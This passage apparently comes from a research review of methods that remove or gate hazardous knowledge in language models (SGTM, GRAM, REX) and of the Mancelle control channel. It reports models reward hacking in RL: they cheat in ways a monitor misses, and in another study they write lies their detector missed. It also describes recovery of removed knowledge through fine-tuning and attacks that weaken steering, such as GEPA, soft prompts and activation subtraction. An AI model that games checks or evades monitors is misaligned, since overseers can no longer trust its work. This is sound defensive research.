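After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved parameters to zero. The 2024 method masked the gradients of activations, which also changed the gradients that reached other parameters. SGTM computes every gradient normally, then discards the ones for parameters that hazardous text shouldn't update. In the bilingual experiment described below, SGTM removed more of the target knowledge than the 2024 method and did less damage to other knowledge.

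### Why unlabelled examples settle there too

Labels for hazardous text are never complete, so if a developer simply leaves the labelled text out of training, the model still learns from whatever the filter misses. Cloud and colleagues found that routing some of the hazardous data also tends to localise what the model learns from the rest of it, an effect they call absorption.

In the example above, masked training left r at 1 and f at 2. An unlabelled biology example then passes through both weights. Their sum is already correct, so there is no error and r doesn't change, even though no mask protects it. If the unlabelled example had come first, both weights would have moved. In a real network, the reserved neurons also have to respond to the new example, so absorption is only partial.

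The absence of absorption in DEMix supports this explanation. DEMix gives each domain its own module and runs only one module per layer at a time, so unlabelled hazardous text never passes through the hazardous module.

Shilov and colleagues measured how much knowledge leaks into the parameters that the developer keeps. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, then removed Spanish. When 20 percent of the Spanish text was unlabelled, the model had processed 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. Its loss on Spanish matched that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7 percent as many. Leakage fell as model size increased from 8 to 64 million parameters.

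They also checked which parameters unlabelled text would update. Spanish text produced much larger updates to the reserved parameters than English text. However, both languages produced updates of similar size to the other parameters, so update size doesn't fully explain why so little Spanish leaked. Spanish is also easy to tell apart from English, and hazardous biology may be harder to separate from ordinary biology.

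### How long recovery takes

To test removal on more realistic data, Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and removed biology, which made up 3.7 percent of the tokens. They then fine-tuned it on an equal mixture of biology and other text until its loss on biology matched that of a model trained on all the data.

| Method | Fine-tuning steps to recover | Biology tokens used (millions) |
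|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 |
| Filtering out biology | 325 | 85 |
| Filtering out biology and related sciences | 350 | 92 |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 |

The original training set had about 137 million biology tokens, so recovery from SGTM took about two-thirds of that amount, while recovery from RMU took about a tenth.

SGTM therefore held up about as well as filtering. Part of its resistance may come from the model being slightly weaker, since it started with a higher loss on general text. When SGTM was compared with filtered models at the same general loss, its recovery curve eventually converged with that of the model trained without biology.

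SGTM preserves more knowledge of neighbouring subjects than strict filtering does. On medicine, chemistry and environmental science, it performed like an ordinary model trained with 38 percent less compute, while the stricter filter performed like one trained with 67 percent less. On general knowledge, the penalty was about 5 percent. These figures are all based on prediction loss, because the models were too small for tests of dangerous abilities. An attacker could also supply the missing information in a prompt.

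### Removable modules in 2026

With strict masking, the full model also learns the restricted subject poorly. Before deletion, the SGTM model's loss on biology matched what an ordinary model would reach with 85 percent less compute. This is a problem for a developer who wants to offer the full model to trusted researchers.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) presents GRAM, which adds a small module to each MLP layer for every restricted domain. In the main experiment, text from a domain always updated that domain's module and updated the shared weights half of the time. The developer can then switch modules on or off for different users. An 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp performed nearly as well as five separately filtered models, using a fifth of the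 training compute.

LoRA adapters, trained on top of a model that had never processed the restricted text, did about as well as GRAM when every document had a label. GRAM did better when half the labels were missing. On the removed domains, it performed like an ordinary model 60 percent of the way through training, while the filtered models and the adapters performed like one 85 percent of the way through. Much of a small model's performance on any text comes from general language ability, so the 60 percent figure doesn't mean that most of the specialised knowledge remained.

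GRAM continued to perform much like filtering in models with up to 5 billion parameters. Anthropic, where some of the researchers work, has not applied it to any Claude model or tested it at frontier scale.

These methods need a new pretraining run. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from already trained mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many MLPs, called experts. Its method, REX, copies the experts used most for hazardous text relative to ordinary text. It trains the copies on hazardous text and the originals on ordinary text, then deletes the copies. Some hazardous knowledge remains, so REX finishes with a light round of RMU.

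After 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning, a Qwen3.5 model's accuracy on hazardous biology questions rose from 32.4 to 42.8 percent with REX and from 44.1 to 78.3 percent with RMU alone. But REX reattaches the removable experts during this fine-tuning and deletes them afterwards, so they can absorb knowledge that would otherwise return to the rest of the model. Someone who fine-tunes the released version doesn't have those experts, so the result mainly shows stability under the developer's own training.

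Routing also works on behaviour. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adds two sets of neurons to a model before reinforcement learning, one to keep and one to delete. When a monitor flags an attempt as cheating, training on that attempt updates only the deletable neurons. The monitor's verdict doesn't change the reward, so the model gains no reward by evading the monitor. This avoids the incentive that led Cundy and Gleave's models to write lies their detector missed.

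They trained Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles in which the model also returned the code that checked its answer. The monitor detected only one of three ways to cheat. Penalising that one led the model to cheat in another way on about 26 percent of attempts. Routing the updates and then deleting the neurons reduced cheating of every kind to nearly zero, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training. Deleting the same neurons without first routing the updates left cheating at about 22 percent. Preventative steering also reduced cheating but did not eliminate it.

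### A control channel built from another model's features

Chat models receive instructions and data in the same stream of tokens, so text in a prompt can override an instruction. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates the two in Mancelle-3B, where an encoder processes control signals and a decoder generates text. Every decoder layer can attend to the encoder's output, but the decoder has no connection back to the encoder.

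The signals come from a fixed vocabulary of 844 units. A developer who picks a few concepts before pretraining may later need others and have to start again, so Castillo and colleagues wanted a vocabulary broad enough to describe almost any text. They began with a sparse autoencoder that has 65,536 features, trained on layer 22 of Google's Gemma 3 4B, and reduced it in three steps:

1. They dropped features that were very rare or very common, along with those that GPT-5.6 Luna judged inconsistent or hard to interpret. This left 16,261.
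2. They grouped features with similar descriptions, in two rounds, into 1,714 clusters.
3. They chose the clusters that together best covered the training text, with a budget of at most 100 active clusters per passage. The result was 844 units containing 7,208 features.

The labels for a passage of about 256 tokens come from running it through Gemma without the preceding text. A unit is active if any of its features is active at any token. The signal marks up to 48 of the most active units as positive and up to 48 others as negative, and omits the rest. Gemma's features therefore determine what each unit means, while Mancelle's training determines which vector represents it and how the decoder uses that vector.

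### Why the model relies on the channel

For a passage y with preceding text c and signal f, the main training loss is

−log p(y | c, f),

averaged over the passage's tokens. The signal is computed from y itself, so it gives the model information about text that it has yet to predict. Suppose the preceding text makes a passage about loans and a passage about ecology equally likely. A model that ignores the signal has an average loss of at least 1 bit on that choice, while a model that uses it can reduce the loss to zero. In general, the possible saving is the conditional mutual information I(Y; F | C), which measures what the signal reveals about the passage beyond what the preceding text reveals.

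To increase this saving, Castillo and colleagues cut documents at 15 percent of the passage boundaries and shuffled the continuations, so that the preceding text poorly predicted what followed. The negative units at these points are those that the original continuation would have activated much more strongly. In a smaller model, this splicing increased steering at full strength by about 12 percent without reducing fluency.

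When the model generates text, the next passage does not exist yet, so it cannot be labeled. A second loss term, with a weight of 0.1, therefore trains the decoder to predict the units of the next passage, and the model feeds these predictions into the encoder. A developer steers the model by blending the predictions with a signal for the desired concept. At full strength, this signal replaces the predictions.

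At lower strengths, a prompt can still influence the channel indirectly by changing the predictions. Castillo and colleagues acknowledge this risk and ran their attacks at full strength, where it matters least.

### Turning a sentence into a signal

A developer can compute the signal for a concept from examples, as the difference in average unit activity between texts with and without it. The developer can also describe the concept in one sentence. A sentence-embedding model converts this description, and the description of every unit, into vectors. The cosine between the sentence and each unit gives the unit's score. After centring the scores on their median and scaling them to lie between −1 and 1, the result is a vector r with one entry per unit. A small trained correction then gives the signal

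g = tanh(r + Uσ(Ve)),

where e is the sentence's vector, U and V are trained matrices and σ is a nonlinear function. Castillo and colleagues fitted the correction once, using concepts outside the test set, to match the signals computed from examples. On new concepts, it raised the cosine with those signals from 0.03 to 0.41.

The effect on steering was much smaller. The average score for how clearly a reply expressed the concept, on a scale from 0 to 2, rose from 1.10 to 1.14, while fluency rose from 0.83 to 0.93. Signals nearly perpendicular to the example-based ones could therefore steer almost as well, much like the refusal vectors that Cheng and colleagues compared.

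Sentences that describe the absence of a concept steer the model toward that concept. To steer the model away from it, the developer has to reverse the signal for the concept's presence.

### Steering strength and attacks through the input

Castillo and colleagues tested steering on 100 concepts, such as rental services and ecological interactions, each with ten unrelated instructions. They used three attacks on 50 of the concepts. In the first, GEPA, a language model repeatedly revises text added to the instruction. The second uses reinforcement learning to train a model to write such text. The third, a soft-prompt attack, adds four vectors that are optimised by gradient descent and need not correspond to real words.

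The main comparison is with Pythia-2.8B, which is similar in size and trained on somewhat less text. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct is a stronger model with far more training. The table gives concept scores before and after each attack, and fluency scores from the test without attacks. "Tuned Pythia" is Pythia fine-tuned on the same steered conversations as Mancelle, with an instruction about the concept in the prompt.

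| Model and steering method | Fluency | GEPA | Reinforcement learning | Soft prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mancelle-3B, signal from examples | 0.97 | 1.33 → 1.23 | 1.38 → 1.33 | 1.30 → 1.06 |
| Mancelle-3B, signal from a sentence | 0.93 | 1.16 → 1.02 | 1.18 → 1.16 | 1.21 → 0.97 |
| Pythia, prompt | 1.22 | 0.45 → 0.34 | 0.44 → 0.51 | 0.45 → 0.40 |
| Tuned Pythia, prompt | 1.08 | 1.66 → 1.41 | 1.65 → 1.14 | 1.66 → 0.56 |
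| Qwen2.5, prompt | 1.57 | 1.24 → 0.32 | 1.22 → 0.27 | 1.25 → 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5, LoRA trained for each concept | 1.57 | 0.95 → 0.51 | 0.97 → 0.49 | 0.95 → 0.39 |

Mancelle steered about as strongly as a prompted Qwen and kept far more of the concept under attack, but its replies were less fluent. Tuned Pythia steered more strongly than either and still had the highest score after GEPA, so the steered conversations may account for part of Mancelle's success. Mancelle did better under the other two attacks. The soft prompt removed two-thirds of Tuned Pythia's score but only about a fifth of Mancelle's.

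The soft-prompt result in the table depends on a restriction that let the attack freely choose only the token's input vector. In Mancelle, each token also selects vectors that the model adds inside the attention of 14 layers, and under the restriction the input vector determined these. When the attack could choose all the vectors freely, Mancelle's score fell from 1.33 to 0.38. The other models don't have these extra vectors, so the restriction makes the comparison fairer, but an attacker with the weights could ignore it.

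A smaller experiment holds the training data and recipe constant. Mancelle-400M scored 1.51 for concept presence, compared with 0.93 for the best fluent method on an ordinary decoder of about the same size. After the input attacks, Mancelle-400M scored between 1.25 and 1.50, and the ordinary decoder scored at most 0.83. Because the decoder kept a similar share of its lower score, these results are better evidence of stronger steering than of greater resistance to the attacks. The experiment lacks an equivalent of Tuned Pythia, the strongest baseline at the larger size.

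The channel may also reduce general ability. Mancelle-400M scored 20.8 percent on MMLU, below both the ordinary decoder's 30.0 percent and the 25 percent expected from guessing. The gap was smaller at 3 billion parameters, where Mancelle scored 35.0 percent and Pythia 38.6. Castillo and colleagues attribute the larger model's lower score to repeating its training data nearly ten times.

### Subtracting the concept from activations

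Mancelle loses its advantage when the attacker can edit activations. Castillo and colleagues measured a difference-in-means vector for each concept in the attacked model and subtracted it from the residual stream about three-quarters of the way through the network. They recorded the largest drop in concept score that preserved at least 80 percent of the original fluency.

| Steering method | Concept score removed (%) |
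|---|---|
| Mancelle-3B, signal from examples | 39 |
| Mancelle-3B, signal from a sentence | 23 |
| Difference-in-means vector, three ordinary models | 51–65 |
| LoRA, three ordinary models | 35–43 |
| Prompt, three ordinary models | 10–16 |

Mancelle's loss falls in the middle of the range for ordinary methods, though the uncertainty is large (17 to 46 percent for the example-based signal). Prompting lost the least, even though another prompt could easily undo it. A prompted Qwen would keep about 1.10 of its original 1.24, while Mancelle would keep about 0.83 of its 1.36. When the attackers subtracted a probe's direction instead, both Mancelle methods lost 15 percent, again within the range of ordinary steering.

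The one-way connection protects the signal in the encoder, but the separate channel doesn't help here because the signal has to enter the decoder's residual stream to affect the text. There, the attacker can measure and subtract the concept like any other.

The experiments don't include attacks that fine-tune the weights. Someone who runs the model could also supply a different control signal without any attack, since the signal has the same effect whoever supplies it.

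### What the fixed vocabulary costs

Mancelle can learn its own encoding for each unit, but it receives no signal for distinctions that the vocabulary lacks. The vocabulary's distinctions come from the features that one sparse autoencoder found in one layer of Gemma, and from other models' descriptions of those features. Half of the units combine five or more features, and the largest combines 176. If phishing and other kinds of fraud shared a unit, a developer could not use that unit to suppress one and allow the other.

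A developer can approximate a missing concept by combining units, but the approximation may not work well. With signals from examples, 37 of the 50 concepts in the reinforcement-learning test reached a score of at least 1 with adequate fluency before the attack. Tuned Pythia, whose prompts can name any concept, reached that level on 47. Castillo and colleagues don't report whether the difficult concepts were the ones the vocabulary covered poorly. Comparing each concept's score with its similarity to the nearest units would test this.

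Adding a unit later would mean labelling text again and training the model to use the new unit. Labelling took only 5 to 10 percent of Mancelle-3B's compute budget, because the model trained repeatedly on the same 54 billion tokens. If the dataset had the same total length but no repetition, labelling would take about half as much compute as pretraining.

Honesty may be especially hard to control through this channel. Gemma processes each passage without the text before it, so the features can't show whether a statement contradicts what the model said earlier. A lie and an honest answer could produce the same signal if they look alike out of context. Castillo and colleagues report no separate results for honesty or refusal.
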